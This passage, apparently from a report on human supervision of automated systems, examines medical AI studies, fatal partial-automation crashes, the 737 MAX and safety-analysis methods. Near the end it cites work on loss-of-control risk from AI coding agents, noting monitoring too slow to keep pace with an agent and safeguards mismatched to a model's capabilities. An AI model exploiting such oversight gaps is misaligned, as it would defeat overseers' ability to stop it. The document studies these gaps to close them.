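| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In Norway, neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. For the six experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 times in Poland (0.53 to 0.89). A loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely for those six doctors, but a smaller one is possible.

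The study is less informative about the inexperienced doctors. Their last phase began on average about two years after their first colonoscopy in the study. Doctors at that stage normally improve with practice, and that improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors also performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in that phase.

Both studies could be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did their unassisted colonoscopies, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. But when a hospital's AI goes down for a day, its doctors are in the same position as the Polish doctors, and a skill that returns after weeks without AI would be little help. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues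 in which unassisted detection did not decline, though learning over that time may again have masked an effect.

Researchers could separate the effect of AI from the effects of season and workload by randomly choosing which centres introduce AI and having doctors at all the centres do some colonoscopies without it.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening in Sweden provides the strongest evidence that supervised AI can work well in practice. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the full results of a randomized trial of about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

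In a trial of routine cancer screening, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings with AI. This is a better result than most of the laboratory experiments suggested, and the trial was far larger than those experiments.

The workflow probably helped. A radiologist looked at every mammogram, including those the AI considered low-risk, so the AI could not keep a patient from human review as the ward's alarm filter could. It was mainly used to select mammograms for a second reading, so radiologists had less to read overall and spent more of their effort on the images most likely to show cancer. Their task was also narrow and familiar, and the image contained the evidence they needed to check the AI's marks.

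The trial was also unusually good at revealing errors that everyone had missed. Researchers followed the women after screening and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. This count includes some of the missed cases that an ordinary count of caught errors leaves out.

| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
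| Share detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had 420 cancers in total and the other group had 355, although random assignment should have put roughly equal numbers in each. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would apparently not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The 12% reduction in interval cancers is a more direct sign of fewer dangerous misses, but it was not statistically significant.

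The trial compared two complete systems, so it can't show how radiologists did on the cancers that the AI failed to mark. In Yan Chen's pilot study, readers detected far fewer of these cancers with AI than without it. A similar drop could have occurred in this trial and been outweighed by gains on the cancers that the AI marked. Suppose the AI marks 85 of 100 cancers and raises detection of those from 75% to 88%. If detection of the other 15 falls from 71% to 39%, the total number detected still rises from about 74 to 81.

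Only the last pair of percentages comes from the pilot, and the others are invented, but they show how a hospital can be right to adopt an AI that saves more patients than it harms and still have a functional gap for the cancers the AI doesn't mark. A second reader who works without the AI might find some of those cancers, but this would use up some of the time the AI saves.

### Counting overreliance in incident databases

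Few organisations follow up cases as the Swedish trial did, so researchers also look for overreliance in publicly reported failures. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, used three language models to label 1,339 incidents in the AI Incident Database. They counted an incident as overreliance only if all three models labelled it as a case of people relying on an AI without adequate checking, and 147 incidents (11%) met this standard.

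The count depends heavily on who does the labelling. One of the researchers labelled 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' labels, and the two sets matched on 78. Agreement was only moderate after allowing for chance (a kappa of 0.53). The models missed some incidents that the researcher counted. If they missed incidents at the same rate across the whole database, the true total could be around twice as high. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels good enough to describe broad trends but not to support stronger claims.

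The larger problem, which better labelling would not solve, is that an incident enters the database only if somebody notices the error, connects it with an AI and makes it public. Fabricated legal citations often meet all three conditions because an opposing lawyer or a judge can look them up. But a missed adenoma might become a cancer years later, and the patient would have little reason to suspect the software or the doctor who trusted it. The count therefore leaves out errors that nobody caught, as does a system's apparent reliability. Official crash reports have gaps of their own.

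The database also doesn't record total AI use, so it can't show how common overreliance is. Reports of overreliance could rise because people check less, because more people use AI, or because journalists have become more interested. Worse supervision could even reduce the number of reports, as it can with a company's own error records.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that evidence on overreliance on language models is scarce partly because researchers lack good ways to measure it. Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that overreliance is common.

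## Accident investigations

Accident investigators examine far fewer cases than incident databases hold, but in much more detail. They can sometimes establish to a fraction of a second what a machine detected and where its supervisor was looking. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs two crashes of Ford cars running BlueCruise. The NTSB recommends changes but can't enforce them.

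BlueCruise steers, keeps a set speed and slows for slower traffic. On highways Ford has approved, drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road the whole time and take over when the system misses something. A camera on the steering column checks where they are looking.

### Two crashes in eight days

On 24 February 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda was stopped in the same lane, and investigators could not establish why. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at that speed. A driver ahead of the Ford, who was not using cruise control, changed lanes and narrowly missed the Honda. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the crash, which killed the Honda's driver.

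The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's centre screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen for a total of four seconds and at the road for one, in three glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Two weeks later he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

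On 3 March, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was doing 72 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Prius had broken down in that lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers. Then the Mach-E hit the Elantra without braking. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

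The NTSB estimates that the Ford's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, roughly twice the state's standard of 0.08 for presuming impairment. A driver camera image taken two seconds before impact shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding a dark object that looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators never got access to her phone, so they could not confirm that she was using it.

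### Who was supposed to do what

Four functions mattered in these crashes.

| Function | Who was meant to do it | Who could have done it | Who did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect a stopped car at night at over 70 mph | Driver, with help from the collision systems | An attentive driver | Nobody in time |
| Brake for it | Driver, with automatic emergency braking as a backup | An attentive driver | Nobody |
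| Notice that the driver is not watching | Driver camera | Driver camera, in part | Camera earlier in each trip, nobody in the last seconds |
| Keep to a safe speed | Driver | Driver, or an optional speed-limit system | Nobody in Philadelphia |

BlueCruise relies on adaptive cruise control to slow the car for traffic ahead. Ford designed this system to ignore any vehicle that its sensors have not detected moving when the car is traveling above 65 mph. Sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped vehicles, especially at long range, and a car that braked hard for all of them would endanger the traffic behind it. The choice is defensible, but the owner's manual doesn't mention it. A driver who has watched the car slow behind hundreds of moving vehicles could reasonably expect it to slow for a stopped one.

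Forward collision warning, which sounds an alert, and automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes, might have filled this gap. According to the manual, both can detect stationary vehicles at any speed the car can reach, though they may perform worse at night. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems of this type to recognise a stopped car under conditions like those in the two crashes.

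A buyer could not have learned this from safety ratings. The main US and European test programmes of the time drove cars towards a stopped vehicle at no more than 50 mph, and the Mach-E did well in them. The results were accurate but didn't cover the speeds at which people use BlueCruise.

Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars. In San Antonio it never activated, and the module that might have shown why recorded nothing. The Philadelphia car's system combines camera and radar data and brakes only when its confidence in a threat reaches 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The car's records show that it first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, 49 feet away, with a confidence of 0. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but nobody knows whether the driver received it.

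Braking a second earlier would have made the crash much less severe. The NTSB calculates that hard braking from 146 feet away would cut a 74 mph impact to about 39 mph. It cites a study of rear-end collisions in which the probability of serious or fatal injury is about 76% at the higher speed and below 1% at the lower one.

Because so much depends on the driver, Ford uses a camera to detect when the driver stops watching the road. Looking away starts a timer, and the car issues an alert after five seconds. But looking back at the road for just 0.2 seconds is normally enough to reset the timer.

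In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver's longest look at the screen was 1.6 seconds, well short of the five seconds that would trigger an alert. He watched the road for only one of those five seconds, yet the system classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for an entire trip without an alert. That driver would watch the road 4% of the time, and at 75 mph the car would travel about 530 feet between glances.

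European safety testers already require a warning when a driver's glances away from the road total 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, which would be well over that limit. The estimate seems too high because it includes a long glance that triggered an alert 29 seconds before the crash, and most of that glance must have come before the 30 seconds began. The data establish a minimum of about 10 seconds, so a European-style warning could have come too late.

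He also received an alert eight seconds before the crash, when the Honda was in plain view about 880 feet ahead. The car did not escalate the alert, so he presumably looked up, but three seconds later he was looking at the screen again. A glance long enough for the camera to register may be too short for the driver to notice a stopped car, particularly one he doesn't expect. In an experiment that the NTSB cites, people watched brief clips of driving scenes, 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. This is another reason to doubt that catch rates from experiments with many planted errors would be as high where errors are rare.

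In Philadelphia, the driver-facing camera recorded with high confidence that the driver was looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before the crash. The camera estimates the direction of her gaze from her eyes and head, but it can't see the space between the top of the steering wheel and the windshield. If she holds a phone there, her gaze still points toward the windshield, and the system classifies her as watching the road.

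The investigators tested this in a stationary Mach-E, with a driver posed to match the image from the crash. When he looked at a phone held at the top of the wheel, upright or sideways, the system recorded his gaze as on the windshield. When he looked at the top of the wheel with no phone there, it correctly recorded his gaze as on the instruments. The test used one man, three inches taller than the driver in the crash, so it shows that a phone can cause this error but not that one did that night.

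While BlueCruise was steering, no system checked whether the driver was drunk or drowsy. The camera is not designed to detect either. Ford has a separate system for drowsiness, but it looks for changes in how the driver steers, so turning on BlueCruise disables this check on the person supervising it.

**Limiting speed.** Ford also offers a system that reads speed limits from signs and maps and adjusts the car's speed. Drivers don't have to use it with BlueCruise, and they can set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. No module records whether it is on. The NTSB infers that it was off in Philadelphia because the car was going 27 mph over the limit. If the system had been on at its most permissive setting, it would have allowed 65 mph, or 75 mph if the camera had missed the work-zone signs, because the car's map still listed the limit as 55 mph.

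With a 1.5-second reaction time and the hardest braking a car like this can manage on a dry road, a driver needs about 330 feet to stop from 72 mph and about 170 feet from 45 mph. Slowing to 45 mph would also have put the car back in the speed range where its emergency braking had done well in tests.

### Alcohol, speeding and Ford's reply

The NTSB lists each driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of the crash and attributes that failure partly to overreliance on BlueCruise. In the Philadelphia crash, it also blames alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and lists speeding as a contributing factor.

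Ford spokesperson Amy Mast said that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor in the crashes, Noble reports in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*.

Alcohol was clearly important in Philadelphia. But in San Antonio, the drunk driver was in the Honda, with a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas limit. Police found no sign that the Ford's driver had been drinking. Alcohol may explain why the Honda was stopped in the road, but it doesn't explain why the Ford hit it, since a car that had run out of fuel would have been just as hard for BlueCruise to detect.

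Investigators found no fault in the parts that drive the San Antonio car, although its BlueCruise module failed to record the crash. The cruise control ignored stationary vehicles because Ford had designed it to, and the camera system classified the driver as attentive because he met its criteria for attention. Looking for broken parts will not reveal a functional gap when every part works as designed.

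Noble also reports that Ford says neither emergency braking nor the speed system was found to be a factor. The NTSB, however, lists the braking system's inability to detect the Honda and Ford's poor integration of the speed system with BlueCruise as contributing factors. Some of this disagreement may be about wording, since Ford may mean only that the two systems did not malfunction.

The evidence for overreliance is less direct than the evidence for inattention. Neither Ford driver gave investigators an interview, and nobody measured what they believed the car could do. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles and seemed to understand BlueCruise. His last three looks at the screen each lasted less than two seconds, the longest glance that federal guidelines recommend when using in-car devices, and people check navigation screens in ordinary cars too. His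 two earlier looks of at least five seconds are better evidence of overreliance, because few people would look away for that long while steering at 75 mph. In Philadelphia, alcohol could explain much of the same behaviour.

### A professional supervisor in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing to drive itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a trained operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit behind the wheel and take over when necessary.

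According to the safety board's 2019 report on the crash, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, far earlier than the Ford detected the Elantra. But the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was about to walk into the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

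The software detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. It then waited one second, because Uber had built in a delay to avoid emergency braking for false alarms and was relying on the operator to act. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking system to keep it from interfering with the test software. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

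So braking in an emergency was up to the operator, Vasquez, who had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. Several months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera recorded the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. A second operator might have noticed that Vasquez was not watching the road, and Uber had not given that job to anyone else.

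The board again listed the operator's inattention first, then added Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez, the operator, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This is a clear case of an authority-responsibility mismatch, because Uber had decided what the car would not do and Vasquez was held responsible for the result.

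### Autopilot and what drivers expect

A single crash can't show whether a problem is widespread. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had evidence from multiple crashes when it closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. Autopilot, like BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while the driver supervises.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. About half lacked enough data or had other explanations. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. Investigators identified 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more.

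NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver engagement were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. It said this created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead people to expect too much.

A fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, had already shown how weak such checks could be. The Tesla monitored the driver's engagement by detecting whether he was applying force to the steering wheel. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and according to the NTSB, the car detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds.

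NHTSA inferred drivers' expectations largely from their behavior, so some drivers may have known the limits and taken the risk anyway. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey cited by the NTSB asked owners directly. Depending on the manufacturer, 12% to 52% were comfortable treating their partial automation as fully self-driving. This wide range suggests that design or marketing affects what people believe, although brands also attract different buyers. Owners who were more comfortable treating their cars as self-driving also reported doing more things other than driving.

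### The 737 MAX: overestimating the pilots

While the drivers in these crashes had too little to do, the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had too much to do. The airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Both aircraft had control software called MCAS, which did not use AI. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings, so the software kept pushing the nose down.

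Boeing's safety case for the 737 MAX relied on pilots to counteract MCAS, its automated flight-control software, if it activated wrongly. According to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In one simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and considered the result catastrophic. The four-second assumption supported a lower hazard rating for MCAS, which made it easier to justify relying on a single sensor.

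Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a failed sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US safety board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the nose-down movement but not the sensor failure. On the accident flights, that failure also made the captain's control column shake and set off speed and altitude warnings, so the crews faced several problems at once, while the test pilots had only one to recognise. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The crew of the Indonesian flight countered the software more than twenty times before they lost control.

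The pilots were fully engaged and were not trusting the automation, so complacency doesn't explain the failure. Boeing had relied on them to recognise the fault and stop it within seconds, without testing whether they could do so under realistic conditions. Its largest error was overestimating how often pilots would catch the fault. A manufacturer can overestimate human supervisors in this way even if it knows exactly how often its machine fails.

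### Near misses and missing reports

On the evening before the Indonesian crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew, who cut the power to the motor MCAS was using and landed safely. Their entry in the aircraft's log did not mention the shaking control column or how they had solved the problem. The mechanics and the next crew therefore lacked this information, and Indonesian investigators listed this among the contributing factors.

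Carmakers are missing similar information. When BlueCruise doesn't respond to a stopped car and the driver brakes in time, the supervisor has caught an error. Ford's driver-monitoring module stores data inside the car after sudden braking, but the investigators needed Ford's help and a tool that is not commercially available to read it. If two drivers crashed into stopped cars and ten others in the same position braked in time, the catch rate would be 83%. With ten thousand others, it would be 99.98%. The two investigations don't provide enough data to distinguish between these possibilities.

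A manufacturer can miss even a fatal crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the investigators called. Ford's cars sent it data about BlueCruise, but not whether the airbags had deployed. Local police could not have determined on their own that BlueCruise had been on.

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was in use within the previous 30 seconds. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 and Ford 35. These counts can't be compared as crash rates, because the companies' systems differ, as do the number of cars and how much people use them. Tesla also learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data its cars transmitted, while Ford learned of at most two that way. The NTSB concludes that the database probably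 misses many crashes. A manufacturer that collects less data will look safer in it, much as an AI looks more reliable when its supervisors check it less.

Tesla's crash count is also incomplete. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that US police record.

Investigators also choose cases because something went badly wrong, so their reports can't show whether partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall. Crash rates are better evidence on that question. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. Partial automation did not lower the crash rate. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so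 newer systems may do better or worse.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

Most near misses stay inside the organisation, and when one becomes public the account may be thin. In September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, who said that US forces had prepared to intercept the ship because intelligence indicated that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo, and officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

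Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, adds that military planes were already in the air and writes that the case appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. Keating acknowledges that CNN's report does not explain how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered.

If CNN's sources are right, the false report passed whatever checks came before the military began to prepare, and somebody found the error before anyone boarded the ship. The published accounts do not establish whether a second person had examined the underlying intelligence, or whether the commanders knew that a chatbot was involved. If a routine review caught the error, human oversight worked, though dangerously late, but if someone noticed it by chance, the next false report might go undetected.

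The role of AI is also uncertain. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. But she thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data come from. The trial in which doctors received wrong advice from ChatGPT did not settle AI's role either.

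### Hindsight and blame

Anyone who reads a crash report knows from the start that a car is stopped ahead, which makes the driver's failure look less excusable. The NTSB concludes that both Ford drivers had adequate opportunity to see the hazard and begin to avoid it. That conclusion is well supported for the San Antonio crash, because the driver had 12 seconds of clear road and the woman ahead of him avoided the Honda.

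The conclusion is less secure for Philadelphia. The road gave a view of about five seconds at the Ford's speed, but the Genesis blocked it for some of that time. From the recorded distances, the Genesis seems to have passed the Elantra only a little over two seconds before the crash. Nobody knows when it left the Ford's lane, because its record covers only the last two seconds. Stopping from 72 mph takes about 330 feet, which the Ford covered in roughly three seconds. Even a sober, attentive driver might have been unable to stop at that speed, but could have braked or swerved. The case is stronger for a driver keeping to the 45 mph limit.

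There are good reasons to hold the drivers responsible. The manual told them to keep their eyes on the road at all times. The San Antonio driver went back to his screen after two alerts. Driving drunk at 27 mph over the limit is illegal whether or not BlueCruise is on. If every crash led only to a redesign, drivers would have less reason to be careful.

But designers can predict much of this behaviour. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation, and it had found inattention stemming from overreliance in every earlier crash with partial automation that it investigated. Its formal findings put the driver's role first, but in a news release from the NTSB (2026), its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, emphasised that manufacturers and regulators must ensure the technology is "designed, monitored and implemented" in ways that keep road users safe.

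These positions are compatible because deciding who deserves blame is a different task from preventing the next crash. Punishing one driver may make others more careful, but changing how the camera counts glances affects every car that receives the change. Design changes also have drawbacks. A car that brakes more readily for stationary objects will sometimes brake for a bridge, and drivers may learn to ignore a camera that issues too many alerts.

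A design change also has to address the gap that the investigation found. According to Noble, starting with version 1.4, BlueCruise works only if emergency braking is on, which is in line with one of the safety board's recommendations. But emergency braking was already on in both crashes.

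## Finding gaps by analysis and simulation

Three people had died in the Ford crashes before investigators worked out which functions nobody had performed. Designers can look for such gaps on paper before they build anything.

### Rating who can do what

One way to find gaps is interdependence analysis, a method for designing teams of people and robots described in *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014). The designers break the job into tasks and list what each one requires, such as sensing or knowledge. They then rate each agent's ability to do the task: green for reliable, yellow for less than perfectly reliable, orange for some ability but not enough, and red for none. They also rate each agent's ability to help another agent do the task. In this second rating, red means that the agent can't help, orange that the other agent can't manage without the help, yellow that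 the help makes the result more reliable, and green that it only makes the work more efficient.

A functional gap shows up as a row in which the agent doing the task is not green and nobody else can make up the difference.

In an invented warehouse, robots carry pallets while a remote supervisor watches six of them through forward-facing cameras. The designers fill in the table like this, with words in place of colors:

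| Function | Robot | How the supervisor can help | Covered by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a route | Reliable | Suggest a faster one | Robot |
| Stop for a person in the aisle | Reliable | Not at all, because the video arrives too late | Robot |
| Tell loose packaging from a solid obstacle | Unreliable | Look at the camera image and decide | Both |
| Notice that the load has shifted | Reliable | Not at all, because the camera faces forward | Robot |
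| Restart after an emergency stop | Unable | Inspect the scene and restart | Supervisor |

Every row has cover. Suppose, though, that the manufacturer tested the robot with cardboard boxes, whose edges its load sensor detects easily. Many of this warehouse's pallets come in clear plastic wrap, and on those the sensor often misses a shifted load. If the designers change the rating for detecting shifted loads from "reliable" to "unreliable", the fourth row has no reliable cover.

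The overestimate also explains why the supervisor can't help. The designers thought the robot could handle the task, so they saw no reason to give the supervisor a view of the load. If they had rated the robot correctly, they would next have worked out what the supervisor needed. Johnson and colleagues group such needs under observability, predictability and directability. Here that would mean a camera pointing at the load, a robot that asks for help at predictable moments, and a way to stop it. Asking only when it is unsure would not be enough, since the robot may be confident and wrong.

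The second row also depends on the robot alone, and a better camera would not change that. Johnson and colleagues faced this problem in a 2013 competition in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. Signals took at least half a second to arrive, so the operator could do little to help the robot keep its balance. The team therefore worked hard to make the walking software reliable. The warehouse equivalent might be a second sensor or a bumper that cuts the power on contact.

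The competition also gives a real example of automation creating a gap. One task was to pick up a hose. The robot could not tell whether it had grasped the hose properly, but the operator could. The team then automated the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back, which left the operator no chance to check the grasp. After "many frustrating failures", the team let the operator step through the sequence and correct it. In the five hose runs that counted, 8 of 50 recorded sequences still failed, and the operator recovered from all eight.

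The team finished first of 26, but that is weak evidence for the method, since good programmers might have won without it. The table contained the warning about the grasp, but the team seems to have acted on it only after the failures.

A rating also shows what a supervisor can do, but not whether they will have time to do it. If two robots need help at once, one has to wait. *A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies* (2025) criticises existing methods for early design for leaving out how coordination unfolds over time. It introduces a simulation toolkit that designers can use before they pay for prototypes.

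### Commands, feedback and false beliefs

A supervisor with the ability and time to help may still do nothing because they believe all is well. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) accounts for such beliefs. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method with accidents in which no part failed. In 2012, for example, a Tupolev aircraft landed so softly in Moscow that the switches sensing weight on its wheels did not activate. As a result, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, did not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as usual and raised the engine power to stop sooner. This accelerated the aircraft, which hit a highway embankment.

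The analysis has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. In the same step, they name the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. In the warehouse, the loss is an injured worker, and one hazard is a robot moving with an unstable load.

Next, they diagram who controls whom and what information comes back. The supervisor can pause, resume or reroute a robot, and receives the forward video, the robot's position on a map and a message that reads "load secure".

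In the third step, they go through each command and look for ways in which it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four, which look like this for the command to pause:

| How the command can be unsafe | Warehouse example |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody gives it | The supervisor does not pause a robot whose load has shifted |
| Giving it causes a hazard | The supervisor pauses a robot in front of a fire exit |
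| Wrong time or order | The pause comes after the robot has begun a turn that tips the load |
| Wrong duration | The pause ends while a worker is still restacking the load |

The last step is to work backwards from each entry to its possible causes. In the first row, the supervisor doesn't pause the robot because they believe the load is secure. Leveson and Thomas use the term "process model" for a controller's beliefs about what it controls, or "mental model" when the controller is a person. The analyst then has to explain how the supervisor's belief came to be false. Perhaps the robot sends "load secure" whenever the weight on its forks is unchanged, even though a load can slide a long way without getting lighter. Or perhaps the robot sends a warning, but the supervisor is busy with another robot or has seen so many false warnings that they ignore this one.

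These causes need different remedies. Reversing the unsafe action gives the requirement that the supervisor must pause any robot whose load has shifted. If the warehouse added this to its manual but left the misleading message unchanged, the supervisor would be no better off than the nurses who had to oversee an alarm filter without seeing what it suppressed.

Analysts can find this problem without first lowering the robot's rating. STPA considers the worst case, and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to leave out an unsafe action just because a safeguard exists. Analysts therefore include the action even if they expect the robot to notice the problem or the supervisor to catch it. The drawback is a long list of scenarios, and a manager deciding which ones to spend money on will put this one near the bottom if they think the robot almost never misses a shifted load.

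The handbook reports that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. Finding more scenarios also doesn't necessarily prevent more accidents.

Several recent projects apply STPA to machine learning and robotics. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts it to reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components, but a trained neural network needs different treatment because its behavior emerges from training. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses STPA for a robot that assists with breast imaging. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), participants mapped the systems around algorithmic tools, and researchers then used the maps in a full analysis. In some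 scenarios they describe, a human safeguard breaks down under operational pressure. The people who do the work are more likely than the designer to know about such pressure.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. They reconstructed the company's safeguards from documents published by real developers. One of the hazards they list is that safeguards "do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level" of the model. This includes the opposite of the warehouse's error, because supervision can also be inadequate when an AI is more capable than its developers think.

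An order to stop an agent can be correct and still come too late. Carlucci and colleagues question whether monitoring that takes 30 minutes is fast enough to keep up with an agent. If an agent makes one change a minute, it will have made about 30 more by the time a person learns of the first bad one.

Carlucci and colleagues also found functions that the published documents don't assign to anyone. The documents mention the power to pause or restrict the AI without saying who holds it, although they name someone who can expand its deployment. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have assigned these functions internally without saying so. They also warn that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly identify different hazards, which is normal for methods of this kind. A buyer who receives a finished STPA should therefore ask who did it and what they assumed.

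### Conditions that expose a weakness

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), gives carmakers a standard for hazards that arise when nothing is broken. It defines safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can lie in the specification, when the designers left something out, or in performance, when a component performs too poorly.

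An insufficiency may do no harm for years, but it becomes dangerous when a triggering condition occurs. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes a triggering condition as a specific condition in a scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behavior.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) analyzes the case of an automated car passing parked vehicles. The car can't correctly predict what a hidden pedestrian will do, which is a functional insufficiency. This insufficiency results from a gap in the specification, because the designers did not specify that areas hidden from the car can contain pedestrians. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. If machine learning handles perception and decisions, the analysis also produces a requirement that the training data include labelled examples of hidden areas.

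The Ford crashes fit the same scheme. The insufficiency is that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles when the Ford is travelling above 65 mph, and the triggering condition is a car stopped in the lane.

The standard covers human behavior mainly under misuse. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), an insufficiency can also be a failure to detect or mitigate potential misuse by the user. On that reading, a driver camera that accepts a 0.2-second glance as attention could count as an insufficiency, even if it measures the glance perfectly.

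The standard doesn't cover everything users might do. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), a forerunner that ISO has since withdrawn, treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as a possible trigger. But ISO excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which it calls feature abuse. Looking at the navigation screen for too long seems to be foreseeable misuse, while hanging a weight on the steering wheel to fool a sensor is feature abuse. Other cases are harder to classify. It is predictable that a supervisor who has dealt with a hundred needless stops will press "resume" without looking, so an analysis that left this out, as a manufacturer might be tempted to do by calling it abuse, would miss a likely gap.

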